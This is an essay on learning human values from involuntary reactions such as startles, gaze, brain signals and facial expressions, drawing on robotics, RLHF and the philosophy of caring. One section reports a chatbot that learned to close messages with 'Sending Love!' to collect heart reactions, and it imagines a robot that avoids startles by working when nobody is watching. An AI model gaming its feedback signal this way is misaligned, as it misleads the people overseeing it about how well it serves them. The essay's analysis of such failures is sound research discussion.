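# Inferring values from surprise, attention and other involuntary reactions

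## Learning values from reactions people do not mean as feedback

People react to events before they decide whether to say anything about them. They flinch, smile, stare and hesitate, and instruments can record changes in their heart rate and brain activity. Researchers in robotics, brain-computer interfaces and language-model training have tried to use such reactions to teach machines what people want, because a person who reacts to an event has probably noticed it and may well care about it. It is less clear how much a machine can safely conclude from a reaction. Work on that question ranges from the psychology of emotion to the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour.

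Suppose a household robot tidying a kitchen lifts a wine glass onto a high shelf, and a person standing nearby is startled. They may fear for the glass, or be delighted because they had no idea the robot could reach that far. They may wrongly think the robot has already let go. Or a door slamming in the next room may have startled them, and not the glass at all. A robot that concluded "high shelves are bad" would be wrong in most of these cases. Even if the person does fear for the glass, they mind the shelf only because the glass might break.

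In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues had a robot arm swing past a wine glass while eight able-bodied people with electrodes on their scalps supervised it. Movements that seemed headed for the glass evoked an error-related potential (ErrP), a change in the brain's electrical activity after a person makes or perceives an error. The researchers used that signal to estimate how far from the glass each person wanted the arm to stay.

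### What the machine is trying to learn

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. For the kitchen robot, it might give 1 for putting a glass away and minus 50 for breaking one. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy, largely by trial and error, to increase the total reward over time. Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult, so engineers often learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in training chatbots, people compare or rate outputs and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Engineers then train the chatbot to score well with that model.

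The designer wants the numbers to reflect the person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts, each pairing an outcome with how the person would judge it if they encountered it. On this account, people can value things they have never thought about, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom. The account also includes some doubtful cases, such as a smoker who values smoking only because they falsely believe it does little harm. A narrower definition works better for judging reactions. It limits values to what a person wants or cares about and would stand by on reflection. The smoker's wish to smoke fails that test, and so would many startled reactions and smiles.

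### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an evaluation that a person gives deliberately, such as a rating, a comparison or a correction. Implicit feedback is information about a person's evaluation that comes from reactions or behaviour they did not intend as instruction to the system. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of facial reactions, makes much the same distinction.

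Whether people intend a reaction as feedback seems the right test of whether it is implicit, but the literature applies that test unevenly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model on the heart symbols that users attach to a chatbot's replies. It calls the hearts implicit, although users must deliberately press and hold a message and then select the heart. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts typed corrections and requests for a better answer as implicit, though many of those are plainly worded instructions. Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which deals with recommendation systems, points out that users may deliberately use signals that the system treats as implicit. Someone might let a video run to the end so that the feed will offer more like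 it. Similarly, a person who learns that a kitchen robot backs off when they flinch could start flinching on purpose.

Developers want implicit feedback partly because explicit feedback is scarce. Wang and colleagues report that 1 to 3 per cent of chatbot users are willing to rate answers, a figure they did not measure themselves, and add that those who do rate often hold extreme opinions. Similarly, in Meta's data, about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Users show satisfaction or dissatisfaction more often in conversation. A labelling method built on GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about 12 per cent of 88,920 conversations in the dataset behind *DRIFT*, and satisfaction in about 5 per cent. But a dissatisfied reply can have causes other than a bad answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined whether poorly written prompts and the model's refusals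 explained the complaints, and its subtitle describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

Asking for more ratings creates its own problems. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that button presses, annotations and comparisons take mental effort and interrupt the interaction, which is a serious problem when a robot acts several times a minute. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, call continuous explicit feedback "very demanding and tiresome". Frequent requests can also make users less satisfied with the product, according to earlier work that Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*.

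Some people cannot easily give ratings. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) note in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* that methods built on speech or physical demonstration can exclude people with motor or speech impairments. They turn to brain signals because gestures and facial expressions do not help someone who cannot move. This may be the best argument for learning from involuntary reactions, although the wine-glass experiment, which was done for the same reason, tested no one with such an impairment.

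Implicit feedback is easier to collect than explicit feedback, but that does not make it better evidence. Cui and colleagues expect it to carry less information than explicit feedback over the same amount of time. It also raises a problem of consent, because people cannot easily hold back a flinch the way they can decline to fill in a form.

### Salience, significance, surprise, valence and arousal

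Everyday speech runs together several properties of a reaction that the kitchen case pulls apart.

Salience is the degree to which something draws a person's attention, for whatever reason. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a neuroscience review, traces it to physical intensity, to novelty or surprise, and to reward and punishment. The wine glass might draw the eye because it flashes in the sun, because the robot has never used that shelf before, or because it was a wedding present. Only the last reason has much to do with significance, which is the importance something has for the person. A treasured glass forgotten at the back of a cupboard has significance but almost no salience. Definitions of salience often include relevance to a person's goals alongside intensity, novelty and surprise, as the one in *Early Salience Signals Predict Interindividual Asymmetry in Decision Accuracy* does.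 A sensor that registers only where attention went therefore cannot tell whether a glass drew the person's attention because it matters to them or because it caught the light.

Surprise is the response to an event that conflicts with what the person expected, and formal measures quantify that conflict. Either surprise or caring can occur without the other. Someone who knew the glass was going on the high shelf feels no surprise, however much they love the glass, and someone who expected it to go in the dishwasher may be surprised without minding.

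Valence is whether a reaction is positive or negative, and arousal is the intensity of bodily activation, regardless of valence. Delight and dread, for example, can both speed up the heart. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes a similar concept, motivational salience, which is the attention that rewards and punishments attract regardless of valence. A facial expression can sometimes indicate valence when a pulse does not. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) summarises work in which observers take a smile as a sign that the person wanted the outcome and wide eyes as a sign that they did not expect it. But Cui and colleagues caution that a smile may also express frustration.

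### From a reaction back to a value

The inference from a start to a value is a case of Bayes' rule, which reasons backwards from an effect to its possible causes. Call the event e, the reaction x, a candidate set of values v, the person's beliefs b and their attention a. Then

P(v | x, e) ∝ Σ P(x | e, v, b, a) · P(v, b, a | e)

where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs and attention, and the sign ∝ means that the results, one for each candidate v, still need scaling so that they add up to one. The first factor is the reaction model: how likely this reaction is, given the event and the person's beliefs, attention and values. The second is whatever the system assumed before it saw the reaction.

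What the robot infers from a start depends heavily on its model of what caused it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the person caring about the glass. In a quiet kitchen, with the person watching the arm, the chance of a start is 30 per cent if they care and 5 per cent if they do not. Seeing a start then raises the probability that they care to about 86 per cent. Now suppose a door slams at the same moment. There is a 90 per cent chance that the slam took the person's attention and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance of a start whether or not they care about the glass. The same start now raises the probability that they care to only 51 per cent. A robot without a microphone could not detect the slam, so it would still report 86 per cent.

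*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general way to build the reaction model. It treats behaviour as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of each option c rises exponentially with its reward: P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(c)), with β standing for how reliably the person picks the better option. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that stopping was worth more to them than whatever it was about to do. This works well for an off switch but less well for a startle response, because nobody chooses to be startled for the sake of what it will achieve. The probabilities for a startle response have to come from some account of how people react.

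*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) gives one such account. An outcome, together with the person's beliefs and desires, produces an emotion, and the emotion produces an expression. An observer who sees the outcome and the expression can then infer the person's beliefs and desires by summing over the possible emotions. The formula has no separate term for attention, so it does not cover the slammed door. It also describes how onlookers think emotions work, which may differ from how they do work, so a machine that used it could repeat the onlookers' mistakes.

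Beliefs need their own term because people evaluate what they think happened. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose attributing the feedback to the behaviour the person believed they saw. If the person in the kitchen is startled because they think the robot has let go of a glass, their reaction is evidence about falling glasses, and the robot should learn almost nothing about shelves from it.

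Limited attention can make even deliberate judgements hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person choosing between two candidates, with log-odds of preferring one of them (the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no) equal to η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after full deliberation, β is how much of that difference their attention picks up (not Jeon and colleagues' reliability), and η is the effect of habits and superficial attractions. If η is zero, a large difference that people barely notice (Δ = 2, β = 0.1) and a small one that they see clearly (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) both produce a 55 to 45 split, and collecting more votes of the same kind does not distinguish them. A near-tie may therefore mean that people are indifferent or that they missed what mattered. Similarly, a person who doesn't flinch at a glass on the very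 edge of a shelf may not care whether it falls, or may not have noticed where it is.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and that any practical model linking behaviour to preferences will be wrong in some respect. Their analysis concerns chosen actions. Inferring preferences from reactions seems unlikely to be easier, since reactions are more loosely linked to preferences.

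### Three questions for the evidence

The formula takes the reaction as given, but in practice a device has to detect it first. Kim and colleagues detected ErrPs in seven people watching a simulated robot with a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, which is the average of the success rates on errors and on correct actions. That is impressive, but many alarms can still be false when errors are rare. If one robot action in fifty is a mistake and both success rates are 91 per cent, only about one alarm in six is genuine. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review of 13 studies, found that all of them took place in laboratories, without everyday disturbances such as slamming doors.

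A detectable signal might still not reflect what a person values. Santaniello and colleagues trained decoders to classify a robot's actions as optimal or not optimal, using recordings from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to follow changes in blood flow in the brain. The decoders reached F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. However, the training labels came from a near-optimal robot policy, and the researchers acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participant really thought. If someone hates having glasses on the high shelf but the policy counts putting them there as optimal, such labels would train the decoder to treat that person's dismay as a mistake.

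A signal that tracks value may stop tracking it once a system is optimised against it. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely a chatbot's reply was to receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained directly for hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. When the researchers added predicted hearts to the chatbot's reward and weighted them too heavily, it began closing its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to earn one. A kitchen robot rewarded for startling people less could take a similar shortcut by putting the glasses away when nobody is in the room, rather than handling them more carefully.

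## What surprise reveals about beliefs and about desires

A person who is startled when a robot lifts a wine glass probably did not expect it to. It is harder to tell whether they also mind. An event can conflict with what someone expected, what they wanted, or both, and researchers have used "surprise" for measures of each kind of conflict.

### Measuring surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions. Two of the best known depend only on beliefs. Shannon surprise measures how improbable an event was in the person's eyes:

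S(y) = −log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the probability they gave event y beforehand. An event they were certain would happen scores zero bits, and a fair coin landing heads scores one bit.

Bayesian surprise measures how much the event changes their beliefs. Write π for their belief about how the world works before the event and π′ for their belief afterwards. Then

B(y) = D(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(θ) log₂ [π(θ) / π′(θ)]

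where the sum runs over the rival accounts θ of how the world works. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the event leaves the person's beliefs as they were, B is zero.

Prediction errors depend on how much the person values the outcome. If r is that value and Q is the value they expected, the signed prediction error is r − Q, which is positive when things go better than expected. The unsigned prediction error, |r − Q|, measures the size of the difference but not its direction.

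Suppose the person thinks the robot has one of two settings. On the low-cupboard setting it puts a glass on the high shelf 10 per cent of the time, and on the high-shelf setting it does so 90 per cent of the time. The person gives the high-shelf setting a 12.5 per cent chance, so they expect the glass to go on the high shelf with a probability of 20 per cent. If the robot puts it there, the Shannon surprise is 2.3 bits. The person's belief in the high-shelf setting rises from 12.5 to about 56 per cent, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.60 bits.

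Unlike that arithmetic, calculating the prediction errors requires knowing whether the person likes the high shelf. Suppose a glass in the low cupboard is worth 0 to everybody. A glass on the high shelf is worth −10 to someone who fears for the glass, +10 to someone who badly wants the cupboard space, and 0 to someone who does not care.

| Person | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Signed prediction error | Unsigned prediction error |
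|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears for the glass | 2.3 bits | 0.60 bits | −8 | 8 |
| Wants the cupboard space | 2.3 bits | 0.60 bits | +8 | 8 |
| Does not care | 2.3 bits | 0.60 bits | 0 | 0 |

The unsigned error differs between people who care about an outcome and people who don't, but distinguishing dread from delight requires the signed error. Researchers disagree about which of the two the brain's response to errors follows. Modirshanechi and colleagues count the unsigned error as a measure of surprise even though it depends on the person's stakes, because it is the gap between prediction and observation when the thing observed is a reward. A neural or bodily signal reported as "surprise" therefore may or may not depend on those stakes.

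An experiment can also accidentally confound improbability with harm. If every unexpected thing a robot does in the laboratory is also a mistake, a signal that follows improbability will rise and fall with one that follows harm, and a decoder trained on the recordings could have learned either. Similarly, Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable when one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, since no recording could then favour either.

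Shannon and Bayesian surprise are both imperfect guides to when people feel surprised. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on the board. Every landing point is very improbable, so every throw has a high Shannon surprise, yet nobody watching is surprised. Bayesian surprise gets this case right, because there is nothing left to learn about the board. But Bayesian surprise shrinks as experience accumulates. Someone who has watched the robot use the low cupboard a thousand times may hardly revise their opinion after one exception, although they would surely notice it. One proposed remedy, confidence-corrected surprise, compares the person's present belief with what someone with no prior opinion would conclude from the same event. A system that tries to predict when people will show surprise has to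 pick one of these measures, and a poor choice will make it misinterpret their reactions.

### Two comparisons behind an emotion

In *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, Reisenzein (2009) describes how a conflict with beliefs could produce a different feeling from a conflict with desires. In his example, Mary wants a politician called Schroiber to become chancellor but believes he will lose, and then learns that he has won.

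Reisenzein pictures Mary's mind as having separate stores of sentences for her existing beliefs, her desires and her new beliefs. "Schroiber wins the election" enters the store of new beliefs. A belief–belief comparator checks it against her existing beliefs, detects a contradiction and produces a signal that she feels as surprise. At the same time, a belief–desire comparator checks it against her desires, detects a match and produces a signal that she feels as pleasure. If the news had conflicted with a desire, she would have felt displeasure. Her attention then shifts automatically to the news, and her mind discards the false belief and the fulfilled desire. Reisenzein thinks these comparators are built into the brain and run without Mary intending it, which would explain why people react before they have time to consider how they feel.

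Several familiar emotions come out as combinations of the two checks:

- Mary is happy about an event if she wants it and becomes certain that it has happened.
- She is disappointed if she wanted it and expected it, and then learns that it has not happened.
- She is relieved if she wanted it not to happen but expected that it would, and then learns that it has not.

(The condition for relief that Reisenzein prints has Mary expecting the unwanted event *not* to happen and then learning that it has. That would be a nasty surprise, so it is presumably a slip.)

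Someone in the kitchen who wants the glass to stay intact will be disappointed if they were confident it would survive and it breaks. They will be relieved if they were sure it would break and it lands safely. Both outcomes overturn a belief, so the belief–belief comparator produces the same kind of signal in each case. A device that detected only that signal could not distinguish between the two outcomes.

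The theory also allows for what Reisenzein calls neutral surprise, as when a person with no interest in politics is astonished by Schroiber's victory but neither pleased nor sorry. Surprise alone therefore doesn't show what a person wants. It doesn't even show what the person is surprised about, because Reisenzein takes the comparators' signals to be like sensations of tone or temperature, which vary in kind and strength but have no content. On his view, people feel surprised *about* something because their attention shifts to it at the same time as the feeling occurs.

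The strength of a feeling is ambiguous too. In Reisenzein's scheme, fear of an event grows with |d × b|, where d is how much the person wants or dreads the event and b is how likely they think it is. A 10 per cent chance of losing a glass worth 10 and a 50 per cent chance of losing one worth 2 therefore produce the same fear. A robot couldn't infer the value of the glass from the strength of the fear without knowing how likely the person thought it was to break.

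One objection to theories of this kind is that people can be terrified of spiders they know to be harmless, which suggests that fear does not need a belief in danger. Reisenzein replies by citing studies in which people with spider phobias, when faced with a spider, rated a bite as much more likely than other people did, though he does not consider this conclusive. If he is right, a flinch is good evidence of what someone believed at that moment, even if they might disown the belief a minute later.

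Even infants seem to treat surprise as information about what is likely. Babies usually look longer at improbable events than at probable ones. *Expecting the Unexpected* reports that this tendency weakened or reversed in infants aged 12 to 18 months after they saw someone else look surprised. The infants appear to have taken the surprised face as a sign that the other person had predicted wrongly, and to have adjusted their own expectations. However, the effect depended on the order in which they saw the faces.

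### When a start counts against an act

Surprise can still be indirect evidence about desire if what people want affects what they expect. People generally expect a competent helper to do what they want. Suppose that a person expects the robot's act with probability 0.8 if they want it and 0.2 if they don't. Suppose also that they start with probability 0.9 when the act is unexpected and 0.1 when it is expected. Then

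P(start | wanted) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

P(start | unwanted) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

If the robot initially thought the act was equally likely to be wanted or unwanted, a startled reaction raises the probability that it was unwanted to 74 per cent. The robot has learned something about desire from a reaction that, in this example, depends only on expectation.

Now suppose the person knows that the robot tends to do the opposite of what they want, perhaps because somebody wired it up backwards. They expect wanted acts with probability 0.2 and unwanted ones with probability 0.8. Wanted acts are now more surprising than unwanted ones, so the two likelihoods swap, and after the same startled reaction the probability that the act was unwanted is only 26 per cent.

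More generally, if c is the probability that the person expects an act they want, and 1 − c the probability that they expect one they don't, then the probability that an act was unwanted, given a start, is 0.1 + 0.8c. At c = 0.5 this is 50 per cent, so the start gives no evidence about desire. A new owner who has no idea what the robot will do is in that position, yet a new robot is the one that most needs feedback. The problem is worse if the owner has already decided that the robot is hopeless, because they expect acts they don't want. A robot that assumes c = 0.8 when the true figure is 0.2 will interpret most starts as complaints and may unlearn the few things it does well.

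If people are right to trust a robot to do what they want, it probably does so most of the time, so the starting probability that any one act was unwanted should be below 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of its acts are wanted, a person's startled reaction raises the probability that this one was unwanted from 20 per cent to about 42 per cent. That might be enough reason for the robot to pause and ask, but hardly enough for it to change course.

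This reasoning resembles what psychologists call inverse planning, which Houlihan and colleagues describe as inferring what people want and believe by assuming that they act sensibly to get what they want. In the kitchen example, the robot also has to know that the person assumes it is acting sensibly on their behalf.

### Reading desires from faces

A facial expression can show whether a surprise is welcome, which a start alone does not. In *Joint inferences of belief and desire from facial expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2014) tested how well adults can infer a person's beliefs and desires from their face. Participants read about Grace, who finds an unlabelled container of white powder while visiting a chemical factory and puts some in her colleague John's coffee. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she thinks the powder is either sugar or poison. Participants learned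 whether John survived and saw Grace's face when she found out.

Grace looked pleased if the outcome matched her desire and displeased if it did not, and she looked surprised if it contradicted her belief. That gave eight cases. For each one, 101 participants judged how plausible the four combinations of belief and desire were. About half of them saw pictures of faces that the researchers had made with morphing software, and the rest saw short films of a professional actor who did not know the purpose of the study.

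People could tell what Grace wanted. They inferred what she believed mainly from her action. If she put powder in a colleague's coffee and looked pleased when he died, she presumably thought it was poison. The surprise in her face hardly helped them infer her beliefs. In seven of the eight cases, other participants who rated how well each possible state of mind explained her expression found it about equally plausible whichever belief she had held.

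In a second scenario, Grace takes no action and only watches the news, where she learns that a plane has crashed on a route John often flies. Participants who saw a single face could tell what she wanted, but they were split on what she had believed. When participants saw two faces, one before Grace learned John's fate and one after, they could infer both. A change from pleased to displeased suggested that her expectation had been wrong, while a steady expression suggested that it had been right. Wu and colleagues had expected a surprised look alone to reveal a false belief, but concluded that it did not. They suggest that surprise intensifies pleasure and displeasure, which makes it hard to distinguish from them, and that it may be too brief to notice and easy to hide.

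A Bayesian model predicted these judgements closely. The researchers asked participants to reason forwards, from a state of mind to a likely face, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the backward inference, from a face to a state of mind. The results correlated at 0.95 or higher with people's own backward judgements of the morphed faces, and at 0.91 for the films. These high correlations show that people's forward and backward judgements agree with each other, but not that either is correct. Grace has no desires, and the researchers drew her face according to the rule that satisfied people look pleased. Nobody in the study had to infer the desire of a real person reacting to a real event, as a kitchen robot would.

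*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2017) also reports a case where participants failed. They could not infer Grace's belief, even from two of her facial expressions, when her action made little sense given her state of mind, as when she wanted John to live and thought the powder was poison. They apparently found it easier to misread her expression than to accept that she had acted against her own wishes. This is the competence assumption again, and here it was strong enough to override the evidence.

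Children learn to read desires before they learn to read beliefs. The same article reviews work in which two-year-olds could tell from someone's reaction whether that person was looking at something they wanted, whereas children do not expect a person with a false belief to be surprised until the age of four to six. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, found that children with an average age of 5.9 could infer both beliefs and desires from changes in a character's expression. The children assumed that a character who reacted happily had been right and one who reacted unhappily had been wrong, and did not take a surprised face as a sign of a false belief. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of 5.0.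 When the expression stayed positive or stayed negative, the children worked out the desire but not reliably the belief. When it changed, the older children worked out both and the younger ones did not. Adults worked out both in every condition.

A robot should therefore watch the person before the outcome as well as after it. An anxious look followed by a smile as the glass settles on the shelf is much better evidence than the smile alone.

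That still leaves open what the person was anxious about. In *What Do You Care About*, Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot whose user is distressed after dropping a cup of coffee. The distress shows that the user cares about the cup or the coffee. If the user later drops an empty cup and is not distressed, the robot can rule out the cup. Luo and colleagues propose a logic for keeping track of such inferences, though they have not tested it on people. The logic assumes that each emotion is caused by only one value, so it cannot represent a user who was upset about both. It also treats a lack of distress as a lack of caring, when the user may have been too busy to notice the cup.

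### Behaviour that fits opposite values

All of these inferences assume something about how wants lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching people can supply that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation.

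For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Suppose a woman always puts her wine glasses on the high shelf. She may want them there and act sensibly. She may want nothing in particular and act from habit. Or she may want them anywhere else and reliably do the worst thing by her own standards. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her for another year would not show which is true.

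For every sensible account of a person, there is a perverse one in which they want the opposite of everything and always fail to get it. If the sensible account combines a planner p with a reward R, the perverse one combines −R with a planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both accounts produce the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that the twin can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The twin needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as one in which the person wants nothing and one in which they want exactly what they do. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify a great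 deal about human error. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number let it influence what they offer for an item, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that realistic accounts are longer with informal arguments and call it a conjecture, but the result about the twin does not depend on it.

This goes further than Skalse and Abate's point that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Watching a rational person act in more situations often reduces that ambiguity, but further observation may do nothing to reduce ambiguity about whether a person is rational.

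*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes from work on social preferences that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". Its method starts from a model of how people choose, so this conclusion does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that such a model has to come from somewhere other than the choices.

### Do reactions escape the argument?

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat it. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing a large pot, having concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

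Suppose Bob turns over a losing hand and Alice beams. Almost anyone would conclude that she wanted the money. Her reaction seems to have settled that question when her action could not. Reactions have the advantage of showing how a person responds to an outcome, separately from the plan that led to it.

The proof still applies to involuntary reactions, though, because it does not require the person's outputs to be deliberate. If a reaction model replaces the planner, the same twin explanation appears, in which Alice wanted to lose and beams when her hopes collapse. The calculation about the startled person contained such a pair. The person is startled with probability 0.74 both when a robot they think competent does something unwanted and when a robot they think contrary does something wanted. Even after a thousand such reactions, the robot could not tell the two explanations apart unless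 it also learned what the person thought of it.

Still, the best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann starts from the fact that nobody seriously believes Alice smiles when her hopes collapse. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions" which they did not learn from observation alone. A shared human psychology would explain these assumptions. People with similar minds can use their own case as a guide to what a smile means, and a machine could be given the same guide.

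The essay *Normative assumptions* applies the idea to regret. When someone says "I shouldn't have done that!", listeners usually conclude that the speaker wanted the opposite of what they got. If the speaker regrets the decision more than the result, listeners also conclude that the speaker chose badly by their own standards. The essay then compares three reasons a buyer might offer more for something. If the buyer has just heard a large random number, most people would call the higher offer a bias. If the seller has complimented the buyer, opinions might differ. If the exchange is being broadcast to the public, paying more looks sensible. The behaviour is the same each time, but people seem to treat it as expressing a real preference when recognisable emotions are at stake. A reader comments that biases are biases because "those aren't the sort of things we care about", and that saying what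 people do care about takes psychology.

A researcher could apply this reply by recording people's faces when they win or lose money, assuming that they would rather win, and then using the resulting reaction model to infer what people want where that is unknown. This seems reasonable. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since it still relies on an assumption that observation could not supply, but few people would dispute that assumption.

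de Font-Reaulx suggests how a little knowledge of this kind might go a long way. He argues that people's values have a rational structure, in which they value many things for what those things lead to, so that a machine can work out new values from ones it already knows. A robot that has learned that someone treasures a glass could infer their views on wobbly shelves and visiting toddlers without waiting for a flinch at either. But this inference also assumes that the person is reasonably rational, and so it extends the shared assumptions without replacing them.

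Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, want to build the missing assumptions from biology. They propose that machines should model how people's feelings arise from the state of their bodies, and they hope that such a model would narrow down which reward functions are plausible. They start with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which moves towards or away from things according to what it senses at that moment, with almost no learned predictions about the future. This simplicity makes the worm convenient to study, but it also means the programme is far from explaining a person's startled reaction in a kitchen.

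Shared psychology can guide these inferences only to the extent that people share it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which individuals changed their minds about which choice was rational. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that individuals also differ in how they combine a facial expression with the situation around it. A reaction model fitted to the average person may therefore be accurate for most people's smiles but consistently wrong for some individuals.

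Even a correct reaction model would not be enough to identify a person's values, because the comparators in Reisenzein's theory check new information against whatever the person desires, including desires they would not endorse on reflection. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit may still be delighted to find a forgotten packet of cigarettes in a coat pocket.

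## Whether noticing something shows that a person cares about it

A smoker who is trying to quit may spot a packet of cigarettes before anything else in a crowded room, and a parent may pick out their own child's cough at a noisy party. It is natural to think that people notice such things because they matter to them. A system that learns from where people look, or from what startles them, relies on the same thought. In the kitchen, the reasoning would go:

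1. Caring about something disposes a person to notice it.
2. This person has noticed the wine glass.
3. So this person probably cares about the wine glass.

The conclusion could be false even if the first two statements are true. Noticing is good evidence of caring only if people seldom notice things they do not care about. A flash of sunlight on the glass weakens the evidence from a glance because it would draw the eyes of indifferent people too. The slammed door weakened the evidence from a startled reaction in the same way.

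### Why attention might reveal what people care about

Scanlon (2002) argues in *Reasons and Passions* that whether a man thinks his wife's feelings are important shows both in what he concludes when he reflects on it and in what occurs to him, what he notices and what he does without thinking. Scanlon regards this as more than a correlation. In a rational creature, judgements about what matters shape what comes to mind, and if that connection mostly failed in someone, it would make little sense to say that they held those judgements. The philosopher Angela Smith, whose work Scanlon credits, argues similarly from lapses such as forgetting a close friend's birthday. The friend may reasonably take the lapse as a sign of how much the friendship matters to the person who forgot, even though that person didn't choose to forget.

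In an earlier book, Scanlon built attention into the definition of desire. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, quote his proposal that a person desires something if the thought of it "keeps occurring to him or her in a favorable light". He gives his own dislike of exercise as an example. He accepts that exercise would improve his health and that this is a reason to do it, but he has no desire to. His wife wants to exercise, and does, for that reason. He thinks the difference is at least partly that the prospect of better health keeps coming to her mind. If he is right, observing what the couple attend to would reveal a difference that their answers to a questionnaire would not, because both would agree that exercise is good for them.

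Other writers connect caring to emotion more broadly. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher whose work Scanlon is discussing, holds that to love something is partly to be guided by what is good for it. The psychologist Nico Frijda held that emotions arise when an event touches one of a person's concerns, so fear for a glass implies some concern that the glass affects. The philosopher Bennett Helm holds that an emotion is a way of feeling that something matters, and that each emotion commits a person to others. Someone who fears for a glass should be relieved when it lands safely and upset when it breaks. Helm thinks caring consists largely in having such a pattern of emotions about the same thing. If he is right, a single startled reaction would be weak evidence of caring, and a consistent run of reactions to the same glass would be much better evidence.

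### Noticing without caring

Copp and Sobel agree that attention can be evidence of desire, but they deny that it is enough. Scanlon describes a man who keeps poring over advertisements for new computers and sees each new feature as a reason to buy one. Scanlon says that this man wants a computer. Copp and Sobel reply that the man might call his preoccupation compulsive, insist that he has no desire for a computer, and wish he could be rid of the subject.

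Addiction makes the problem more serious. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting, which is close to appetite or craving, and liking, which is close to how good something tastes. The two have distinct neural processes, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Berridge and Terry Robinson use the term "incentive salience" for a cue's power to attract attention and prompt pursuit, which it acquires when the brain associates it with a reward. In their theory, repeated drug use sensitises the brain systems behind wanting, and cues can go on triggering stronger cravings even as the pleasure fades. The smoker who sees the packet first may therefore crave something they barely enjoy and have decided to give up. Their glance is good evidence that they want a cigarette, weaker evidence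 that they would enjoy it, and hardly any evidence that they would endorse that desire on reflection.

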